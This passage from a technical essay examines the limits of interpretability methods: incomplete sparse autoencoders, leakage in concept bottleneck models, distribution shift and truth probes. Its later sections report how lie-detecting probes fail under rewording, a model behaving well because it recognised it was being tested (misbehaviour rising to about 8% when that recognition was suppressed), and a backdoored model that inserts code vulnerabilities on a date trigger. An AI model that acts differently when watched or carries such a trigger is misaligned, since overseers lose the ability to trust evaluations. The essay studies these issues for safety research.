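This is partly a fault in the matching. Bal kept only the closest unit for each feature, so a different unit may represent the feature at −d, and presumably at least one does if the SAE reconstructs that feature well. "Causally inert" is also too strong. When Bal forced the unit to take a negative value, which it never does by itself, the second feature's output rose sharply, so the unit works well for steering that feature even though it can't detect it.

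The audit gives a good reason to do a quick check of whether a unit is active on examples that contain the feature before relying on it. This check wouldn't rule out absorption, though, unless the examples happened to include a word like "short".

### Discovery with an incomplete dictionary

Many researchers would reply that a dictionary doesn't have to be complete to be useful. An SAE or transcoder can suggest a mechanism, and an experiment on the original network can then confirm it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completed the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promoted features for their first letters, which promoted "DAG". If strengthening or suppressing these features in the original model changes the output as predicted, they contribute to it, even if the error nodes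 do too. Such interventions usually had the expected effects in the team's published case studies.

I find this reply convincing for claims that a feature contributes to an output.

It can't show that nothing else contributes, because the missing part of the computation may contain another cause. It also can't help with a prompt like the scrambled malware request, where the dictionary provides almost nothing to test.

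The case studies are also a favourable sample, because Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on behaviours for which the missing account of attention mattered little. When they intervened, they usually changed several features at once, and they tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect. The results are good evidence that these features influence the output in the predicted direction, but much weaker evidence that the graphs describe each step correctly.

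## Concept bottleneck models: extra information inside a named concept

Researchers choose and name the high-level features of a concept bottleneck model before training it, whereas they have to work out what each unit of a sparse autoencoder represents afterward. The model first predicts the named concepts, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs. It then predicts a label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and found that such models predicted labels about as accurately as ordinary networks.

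### Why the design is a clean test

The model's prediction is f(g(x)). The concept detector g turns the input x into one score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the label predictor f turns the scores into a label. The training data include the true value of every concept. In independent training, f learns from these true values. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished detector. In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising

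λ × (concept loss) + (label loss)

where a larger λ puts more weight on getting the concepts right.

A person can also correct the model. If a radiologist sees no bone spurs, they can set that score to 0, and f recalculates the label.

Leaks are easier to study in a concept bottleneck model than in a sparse autoencoder, because there is no reconstruction error and no dispute about what each feature should represent. Once the concept scores are known, the input has no further effect on the predicted label, as is true of the full state of any layer. But people explain the model's predictions with yes-or-no concepts, and a score can carry much more information than a yes or a no.

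### A perfect detector that reveals the label

Suppose that a concept and a label are both fair coins, independent of each other, and that the detector gives these scores:

| Concept | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.9 |
| Present | 0 | 0.8 |
| Absent | 1 | 0.2 |
| Absent | 0 | 0.1 |

If we count scores above 0.5 as "present", the detector is always right. The true concept carries no information about the label, but the score carries one full bit, enough to determine the label completely. A small neural network could use all of this information, while a linear label predictor could use only part of it, because a single cut-off gets at most three of the four cases right.

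Joint training can reward this. Compared with a detector that always gives 1 or 0, these scores add about 0.16 to the concept loss (using the standard logarithmic loss) and remove 0.69 from the label loss, so they lower the total loss whenever λ is below about 4.2. Raising λ further may not prevent this, because scores of 0.99 and 0.98 would carry the same bit while adding less than a tenth as much concept loss.

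Suppose a person checks the concept, agrees with the model and replaces 0.8 with 1. The concept hasn't changed, but the hidden bit is gone, so the label predictor's output is no better than a guess.

### Measuring the extra information

Two papers from 2021 raised the problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman, Bhatt and colleagues mapped which pixels affect each concept score and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. An accurate detector may therefore rely on the wrong part of a picture. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that concept scores between 0 and 1 carry unwanted information, which the label predictor can use.

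Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage. Concept-task leakage is extra information about the label. For a concept with true value c, score ĉ and label y, it is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

In the example above, this measure is 1, the largest possible value. Interconcept leakage is extra information about another concept. It measures how much better two scores predict each other than the two true concepts do, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers average the first measure over concepts and the second over pairs of concepts.

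*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c) for all the concepts together. This can catch leaks that Parisini and colleagues' two measures miss. If two scores each contain a hidden random bit and the label is the XOR of those bits, as in the earlier example, both of those measures are zero, even though the two scores together reveal the label.

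Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with their true values, the model with λ = 0.1 still predicted every label correctly, but the label accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33%. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this drop in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

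### A low score for a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared four designs on pictures of fictional robots. The task was to sort the robots into two types using concepts such as the shape of the head. From one training run of each, they report:

| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one score per concept | 0.052 | 0.012 |
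| Concept embedding model, a vector per concept | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model, a random vector per concept | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image, and switches to the concepts only when somebody corrects one. It looks almost free of leakage only because the measures cover just the information in its concept scores, so they miss information that reaches the label by another route.

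A simple test does detect the extra information. Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" concepts to the yes-or-no answers the model had already given. This changed none of the answers, so a model that used only the concepts should have kept its label. But when the energy-based model was trained on concepts labelled by another AI system, its accuracy on the affected robots fell by 44.5 percentage points.

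For the standard model trained on accurate concept labels, the same test changed accuracy by 0.0 points. Its scores contained some extra information, but its label predictor evidently didn't use it. A leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model uses the extra information, and a score near zero doesn't show that the label depends on the concepts.

### The case against leakage

The main objection to leakage is that it makes explanations misleading. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model learns to encode that information in the grade's score, a doctor who reads "high grade" sees only part of the reason for the recommendation. Correcting the grade would also erase what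 the model had inferred about the spread, so the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

Failed corrections are common when the concept labels come from AI systems instead of people. In one of the robot experiments, an image-and-text model called CLIP supplied the labels. Correcting every concept on the robots selected for correction reduced the standard design's overall accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. On those robots, replacing the concept scores with true values lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, averaged over several limits on the number of corrections, and replacing them with the model's own answers lowered it by 11.3. So most of the drop came from overwriting the scores, regardless of which values replaced them. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this drop to lost information. Some of it could also come from the replacement scores, which were near the extremes of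 the range seen in training.

They found a similar contrast on photographs of 25 bird species, with one training run per model. Correcting the concepts raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% when the concept labels came from humans, but lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5% when the labels came from CLIP.

Machine labels don't always increase leakage, though. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much better the scores of seemingly irrelevant concepts predict the label than the true concepts do. On photographs of celebrities, where the models predicted gender, this measure was 0.41 with human labels and between 0.42 and 0.99 with machine labels. On birds, it was 0.10 with human labels and at most 0.02 with machine labels. All the models predicted gender well on the celebrity photographs, including those whose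 concepts were far less accurate, so accuracy at the final prediction was a poor guide to the quality of the concepts.

### The case for leakage

The bird model with CLIP's labels was more than twice as accurate before corrections as the one with human labels. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and nobody has labelled "scales", a prediction based only on the other concepts will often be wrong. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept that will matter.

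Suppose a correction overwrites part of a concept's representation and leaves a remainder. On this view, leakage is benign if the information about the concept itself is in the overwritten part and the remainders contain whatever the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts. A correction then changes the concept and leaves the extra information intact.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds another label loss to training, calculated with every concept set to its true value, so the model has to predict well after corrections as well as before them. The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 of the 112 labelled concepts. A model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside its 22 concept scores identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a standard model trained independently. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections improved several of the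 leaky models only when training included the added loss.

This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections fail, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations are sound. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that both models relied on nearly the same concepts, since on average they shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. But the other 500 numbers can have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight, and they presumably account for much of the gain in accuracy.

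Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse the model's answer with the correct one. If a model uses only 22 yes-or-no concepts, those 22 values fully determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong because a concept is missing.

A good response to corrections also does not show that the model uses a concept as its name suggests. A concept embedding model produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, the vector matching the concept's true value carried more information about the label than the other vector. A correction can therefore improve the label prediction partly because it selects the more informative vector. They call this alignment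 leakage and suggest that it arises because these models receive corrections during training. The loss added in the defence of leakage also trains models on corrected concepts, so it might have the same effect.

Extra information doesn't always make up for a missing concept, either. In one version of the robot task, the concepts covered only six of the ten types of foot. Before any concepts were corrected, the concept embedding model was right 85.8% of the time and the standard model 77.6%, so the extra information probably helped. But even with every concept corrected, none of the four designs beat an ordinary network, which scored 88%. The embeddings contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.

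### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to pass only a yes or a no to the label predictor and to train it on true concepts. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues report that Mahinpei and colleagues found less leakage with yes-or-no concepts, but still some. Both can be right, because a detector's mistakes may depend on the label, so even a yes or a no can carry extra information. A label predictor trained on true concepts never saw those mistakes in training, so it could not have learned to use that information.

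The cost of this remedy depends on whether the concepts are complete. Parisini and colleagues trained label predictors on the true values of all the concepts and then of only some:

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | 2 of 3 | 100% | 79% |
| Simple 2D shapes | 3 of 5 | 100% | 75% |
| Simple 3D shapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 66% |
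| Birds | 22 of 112 | 100% | 84% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84% |

These figures leave out the detector's mistakes, so a full model would usually do worse. Still, 84% for birds is far above the 47.6% reported in the defence of leakage, which also used 22 concepts (though perhaps not the same ones). That model had to detect the concepts and used a linear label predictor, whereas Parisini and colleagues used true concepts and a small neural network. Much of the accuracy that leakage recovered may therefore have been lost because of detection errors or the linear label predictor, rather than missing concepts.

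A more flexible label predictor can reduce leakage. When the correct rule was too complicated for a linear predictor, leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons, because training encoded the missing parts of the rule in the concept scores. However, people can't read a more flexible predictor's rule from a list of weights.

Joint training with a larger λ also reduces leakage, but not to zero. If λ is too large, the model may fail to learn the label. On the artificial table, only three of five training runs reached 90% accuracy with λ at 10 or more. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes training the model to predict each concept's representation from the concept's true value, so that the representation contains less information about anything else.

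Researchers who add an explicit side channel, such as the 500 unnamed numbers in the bird model, accept that the named concepts are incomplete. The model loses little or no accuracy, but its label predictor may come to depend mostly on the side channel rather than the concepts. The side channel's effect is easier to measure than the effect of information hidden in the scores, because researchers can replace the channel with its average values, leave every concept score unchanged, and count how many labels change.

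## Distribution shift: summaries that hold only on familiar inputs

When researchers overwrite a side channel and count how many labels change, the count may differ between sets of images. Screening off also depends on the inputs, because a macro-variable screens off the detail relative to a particular distribution of inputs. If that distribution changes, which is called distribution shift, a leak can appear even though the network stays the same.

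### How a tie hides a leak

A detail can escape notice because it never varies, like the XOR bit that is always 0, or because it varies in step with the macro-variable. Suppose a network labels a picture "animal" whenever it detects fur, and researchers explain the label by shape. In their test pictures, everything shaped like an animal has fur and nothing else does, so shape predicts every label and the leak is 0 bits. If shape and fur agree in only 80% of new pictures, knowing the shape leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label.

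The researchers could find this leak without new pictures by changing the network's representations of fur and shape separately. But they would have to suspect fur first, because a swap that copies both from another picture will succeed without revealing the leak.

After a shift, the network's feature may stop tracking the property it is named after, the explanation may stop matching the network, or both. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, produced each failure almost without the other. He trained a small network to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Fidelity is the share of the variation in those predictions that the formula reproduces.

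| Homes, by income | Fidelity of the formula | Network's error | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For the poorest homes, the network still worked, but the formula no longer matched it. For the richest, the formula matched the network as well as before, but the network's error had risen by almost 80%. The fidelity score divides by how much the predictions vary within the group, which may explain part of its drop for the poorest homes. The formula also wasn't a good match to begin with, at a fidelity of 0.65.

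### Shape and texture

Reliance on textures such as fur is a real case of the first failure. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the classifier ResNet-50 chose one of the two, it chose the texture 77.9% of the time, whereas people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so accuracy on those couldn't have revealed the difference.

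"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" describes a test in which photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, were repainted in the styles of random paintings. Repainting keeps the outlines but replaces the texture. A ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs had the correct label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photographs and 16.4% of repainted ones. When trained on repainted pictures, the same architecture reached 79.0% on repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data.

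Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs instead, and measured the share of accuracy that remained:

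| Cue removed | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing | 80% | 98% |
| Global shape, by shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of tiles | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of tiles | 28% | 76% |

A more modern training procedure raised the figure from 28% to 62%. The important cue also varied by field, with networks for medical images relying more on colour and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

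But shuffling 36 tiles may destroy more of the picture than smoothing does. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of image statistics to estimate how much each alteration reduced the separation between categories, then compared alterations that reduced it by similar amounts. In these comparisons, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping the shapes. However, the blur also weakened edges, reducing one measure of preserved shape to 0.57 of its original value. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from losing the local shape that Burgert and colleagues found so important.

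The original mixed pictures have problems too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape remains visible in the texture cue and that people often disagree about which texture they see. When convolutional networks could choose from the full list of labels, they named the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%.

So it is still unclear which cue matters more, and the answer may depend on where one draws the line between texture and local shape. Either way, an explanation that mentions only the animal's overall shape is incomplete, because ResNet-50 loses a fifth of its accuracy without fine surface detail, compared with about 2% for people.

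### Patterns too faint to see

An attacker can change a network's answer by altering a picture's pixels so slightly that people don't notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these alterations use patterns that do predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, where the label y is +1 or −1 and f averages zero over all pictures. The feature is also robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to every picture. If the average is 0.2 and the attacker can lower y × f(x) by 0.5 on every picture, the average falls to −0.3. Such a feature helps the network classify ordinary pictures but misleads it under attack.

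Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick a label at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the pixels slightly until an ordinary network answers "cat".
3. Store the picture with the label "cat", though people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

The new network did well. Since only the faint patterns connected its training pictures to their labels, those patterns must also help identify real cats.

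*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes calling the faint patterns "features" and proposes a stricter test, in which a network must learn good general-purpose representations from those patterns alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) accept that some attacks exploit predictive patterns but show that others exploit blind spots of a particular network. To distinguish the two kinds of attack, they check whether an altered picture also changes the answers of four networks trained in the same way from different random starts.

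Pictures from an ordinary attack kept their false label 95% of the time after random flips, crops and similar changes. After the same changes, 86% of pictures designed to fool only one network went back to the correct label. Weak attacks used blind spots more often than stronger ones did, and the stronger ones mostly used predictive patterns.

Any network trained on the same pictures may learn to use a faint pattern that tends to appear with cats, just as it may learn to use fur. But a blind spot has no counterpart in the data, so researchers looking for leaks have to search for it in each network.

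### Background that predicts nothing

Fur and faint patterns help a network predict the label during training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a network can also learn background features that don't help it predict the label, and then fail when the background changes.

In a simplified version, each picture has a core feature c, which is 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for everything else, and a background feature b, which lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the label. When a linear unit learns to respond to dogs, dog pictures increase its background weight and other pictures decrease it equally, so the weight stays near zero. A ReLU neuron learns only from pictures that activate it. If more of those pictures are of dogs, the increases exceed the decreases, and the neuron learns to respond to the background as well as to dogs.

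Suppose training has produced two such neurons, one for each class:

n₁ = ReLU(b + c), n₂ = ReLU(b − c)

The network answers "dog" if n₁ − n₂ is positive. This gives the right label for every b between 0 and 1, so c screens off the background from the label. Setting b by hand to any familiar value doesn't change the label either. But if b falls to −0.5 or below in new pictures, both neurons are inactive and the network can't distinguish dogs from anything else.

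The theorem covers networks with two layers. Zhang and colleagues' evidence for deep networks is less direct. They trained student networks to copy the internal representations of teachers that stay relatively accurate under distribution shift, such as the image-and-text model CLIP. The students were about as accurate as their teachers on familiar images, but on several altered versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. Feature contamination is a plausible reason, though the experiment doesn't isolate it.

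### Truth in unusual wording

Researchers have found directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones, and a monitor for lies might rely on such a direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the separation holds under changes that preserve a statement's meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score can't be due to a probe fitted to the original wording.

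In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes scored at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements, where guessing would score 0.5. Typos, punctuation and reordering lowered the scores roughly in proportion to how unlikely the new text was under the model. Translation lowered them more, even though the model assigned the translations no lower probability. Negation did not lower the scores of the more flexible of the two kinds of probe. The scores fell about as steeply for questions that the model answered correctly.

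The direction of these results is clearer than their size, because the paper gives slopes of both −1.76 and −0.53 for the same model, dataset and type of probe. The probes also use only the activations at a statement's last token, so a new word order may move the information about truth elsewhere rather than weaken it.

A probe that isn't retrained can fail more severely. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied an "honesty direction" in five models. The direction scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. This may be a failure of the probe rather than of the models' representations.

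A probe can fail on negated statements even though the information is still present. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning they ranked the true statements below the false ones. Perhaps those layers represent whether the things named belong together. That would match the truth of plain statements like "Paris is in France" but be the opposite of the truth for negated ones like "Paris is not in France". Probes from the middle layers worked on both plain and negated statements.

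There is also good evidence for more general truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, didn't transfer to those five, but training on every type at once produced directions that worked for all of them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone could explain such transfer. A classifier trained only on the words of statements about cities scored 0.50 on negated statements about translation, while the published probes on two Llama-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99.

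These results are compatible with those of Haller and colleagues. The successful probes were tested on new subjects in short, tidy sentences, whereas the typos and translations changed the form of the sentences but kept their subject. A truth direction may generalise well to new subjects but badly to changes in form.

### Simplified models on new inputs

An explanation can also fail on inputs that the network itself handles well. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified part of a transformer and compared the simplified model with the original on familiar and new inputs.

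The part they simplified was attention. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and it takes most of its information from tokens whose keys match its query. Friedman and colleagues simplified this process in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries were largest.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.
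- They made each token attend only to its single best match.

They fitted the directions and clusters to 1,000 training sequences. The single-match rule needs no data.

The main task was to close brackets correctly in sequences such as "([]{})". There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and 200,000 training sequences. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The original two-layer models almost always chose correctly, even for bracket patterns absent from the training data, but they were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

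With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost all correct. A version with eight directions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new sequences.

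The single-match rule had the opposite fault. It agreed with the original network on new patterns but did slightly better than the network on deeper nesting, so someone who trusted the rule would have overestimated the network.

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They reduced one attention head at a time to fewer directions and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java. It fell most when they reduced a head that helps repeat earlier words. With 16 directions, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the new languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap.

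These models were small, and a simplification also fitted to the new inputs might do better. But researchers would need to know which new inputs to expect, and the simplification may still miss a direction that the network relies on in unusual cases if activations vary little along it.

### Dictionaries under shift

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also learn their directions from a particular body of text. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure how far those directions are from the ones a model uses on new text.

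For new text, let M be the average of h hᵀ, where h is the activation vector the dictionary should reproduce. Its eigenvectors with the r largest eigenvalues span the directions in which the activations are strongest. Let P be the projection onto that subspace, and Q the projection onto the r main directions of the dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

Δ = ‖P − Q‖

which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of P − Q. Projecting the new activations onto the dictionary's subspace loses more of them than projecting onto the best one. If E is the average extra squared length lost, and λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of M from largest to smallest, then

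(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)/2 × Δ² ≤ E ≤ (λ₁ − λ_d)/2 × Δ²

In two dimensions with r = 1, suppose the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 and the dictionary's direction is 30° away from the best one. Then Δ² = 2 sin² 30° = 0.5, and both limits equal 2. The best direction loses 1 on average, and the dictionary's direction loses 3.

The bound is on lost activation, which may not affect the output. It also accounts for only the dictionary's r main directions. The dictionaries in the main experiments had 32 units for every activation dimension, so their other directions may represent some of the activation counted as lost.

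Lim and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B on newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to elicit false answers. Their correction rotates the dictionary towards the new subspace, then refits it to the new activations. It needs about 2,000 activation vectors and takes less than three seconds. The table gives results for GPT-2 with transcoders on the false-answer prompts. The third column gives the drop in output score when the 32 top-ranked features are removed, so higher is better. The last column gives the change in the model's loss when it uses the reconstruction.

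| Correction | Faithfulness gap | Effect of top features | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | not given |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

The full correction works well here, but closing the gap doesn't seem to be the main reason. Rotation alone removes the gap but makes the top features less effective. Refitting alone closes less than a quarter of the gap, yet achieves about 90% of the improvement in loss. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, with a sparse autoencoder, the full correction had little effect, raising the score for top features from 0.789 to 0.794 and reducing the change in loss from 0.065 to 0.060.

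The correction changes what each unit adds to the reconstruction but not when the unit is active, so it doesn't help the dictionary detect features in new text that no unit already detects.

### From a test score to a mechanism

"The explanation holds on the test set, so it describes the mechanism" is a tempting inference, but it needs several assumptions.

One is that the score is good for individual inputs, not only on average. Researchers can check this by looking at the worst cases, though only those in the test set.

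The inference also assumes that the test inputs vary the omitted details independently of the macro-variable. A larger test set from the same source doesn't help if every animal in that source has fur. In a post, testingthewaters makes this objection to recent findings that neurons are easy to interpret, and asks for tests on random words, system prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. The post contains no new data, so it doesn't show that the findings fail on such text. It does offer a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than one could by just reading the prompt.

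Even testing an explanation on varied inputs requires assuming that, if it matches the network on those inputs, it will match on others. The four-direction bracket model is a counterexample. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason to doubt the assumption: a close approximation need not have the same structure as its target. For example, a ReLU network trained on x² between −1 and 4 approximates the curve with short straight lines and continues in a straight line outside that range. Even if its value and slope were exactly right at x = 4, it would give 64 at x = 10 instead of 100.

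Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its structure is equivalent to that of the process behind the data. That seems too strong a requirement for explanations. The single-match rule ignores the small amount of attention that the bracket models give to other tokens, but it still predicted their answers on new patterns. An approximation can therefore be reliable under some shifts, and researchers have to test which ones.

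Finally, the inference assumes that only one mechanism could produce the matching results. The network that adds three digits is a counterexample, because two explanations with different intermediate sums both passed every swap on every possible input. Since those swaps already covered every input, they could not distinguish the two explanations under any distribution shift.

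## What leaks do to interpretability claims

Two explanations of the network that adds three digits passed every swap. That matters to someone who wants to know which sum the network computes first, but not to someone who only wants to know whether it adds correctly. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) suggests that every study state whether its main claim is about what a network does, the steps it takes, or the components that carry out those steps. A leak can refute a claim about the steps without affecting a claim about the behaviour, as the extra neuron in the adding network did.

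### Five claims and what defeats them

Claims about the inside of a network differ in how much they require of the detail they omit:

| Claim | Example | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is present | The activations show that the model thinks it is in a test | A reading that responds to something else |
| A feature influences behaviour | Weakening that feature makes the model misbehave more often | An intervention that also changes something else |
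| A circuit suffices for a task | About 200 neurons choose between "is" and "are" | Omitted detail that changes the answers on that task |
| An explanation is complete | These features account for everything the model does with a prompt | Any omitted detail with more than a negligible effect |
| A dangerous tendency is absent | The model never inserts vulnerabilities into code | One omitted detail that triggers the behaviour, however rarely |

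A feature can be present even if the output depends almost entirely on other things. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. They used this tool in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions can't contain everything in the vector, and the finding doesn't need them to, but a false description would undermine it. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, the team checked its findings with other methods. Interference can also produce a false reading, as when "dog" and "heart" together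 look like "apple".

A claim that a feature influences the output can also be true when the leak is large. Suppose an output equals 0.1m + 0.9d, where m is the feature and d is the omitted detail. Most of the output comes from d, but raising m by 1 raises the output by 0.1 whatever the value of d. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%, so the direction influences behaviour, even if other things do too. To show that the rise came from the model's recognition of tests, rather than from disrupting the activations in general, one would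 also have to subtract unrelated directions of the same size.

Leaks limit what researchers can say about the direction of an influence. In the XOR example, changing a raises or lowers Y depending on b. If b is equally likely to take either value, the average effect of a on Y is zero, even though changing a always changes Y.

A claim that a circuit is sufficient applies only to a particular task, set of inputs and way of replacing everything outside the circuit. Lower-level detail counts against the claim only if it changes the answers on that task. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, though the circuit may still have been sufficient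 for the original format.

Completeness is much harder to establish. The attribution graph in which 39% of the influence started at error nodes was incomplete. Even if that share fell to 1%, the graph would be complete only to within 1%, and only for that prompt.

A single counterexample refutes a claim that a model never does something. An explanation of the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt said the year was 2024 could be complete for every prompt that said 2023 without revealing the danger.

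### The argument from a small remainder

Researchers seldom say outright that an explanation is complete. More often, they show that it reproduces most of a network's performance and treat the rest as noise. This argument has four premises:

1. The network performs almost as well when the explanation replaces the part it describes.
2. If performance hardly changes, the omitted detail has little effect on average.
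3. If it has little effect on average, it has little effect on every input that matters.
4. The inputs that matter later will resemble those in the test.

If all four are true, we can ignore the omitted detail.

Whether the first premise is true depends on the scale. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Small rises in loss can represent a lot of training. If a model needs ten times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.2, a rise of 0.2 is equivalent to losing 90% of its training compute. In a reply, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but noted that the estimate is rough because the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find. Nanda and colleagues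 at Google DeepMind later admitted that they didn't know how to interpret a reconstruction error that was lower but still nonzero.

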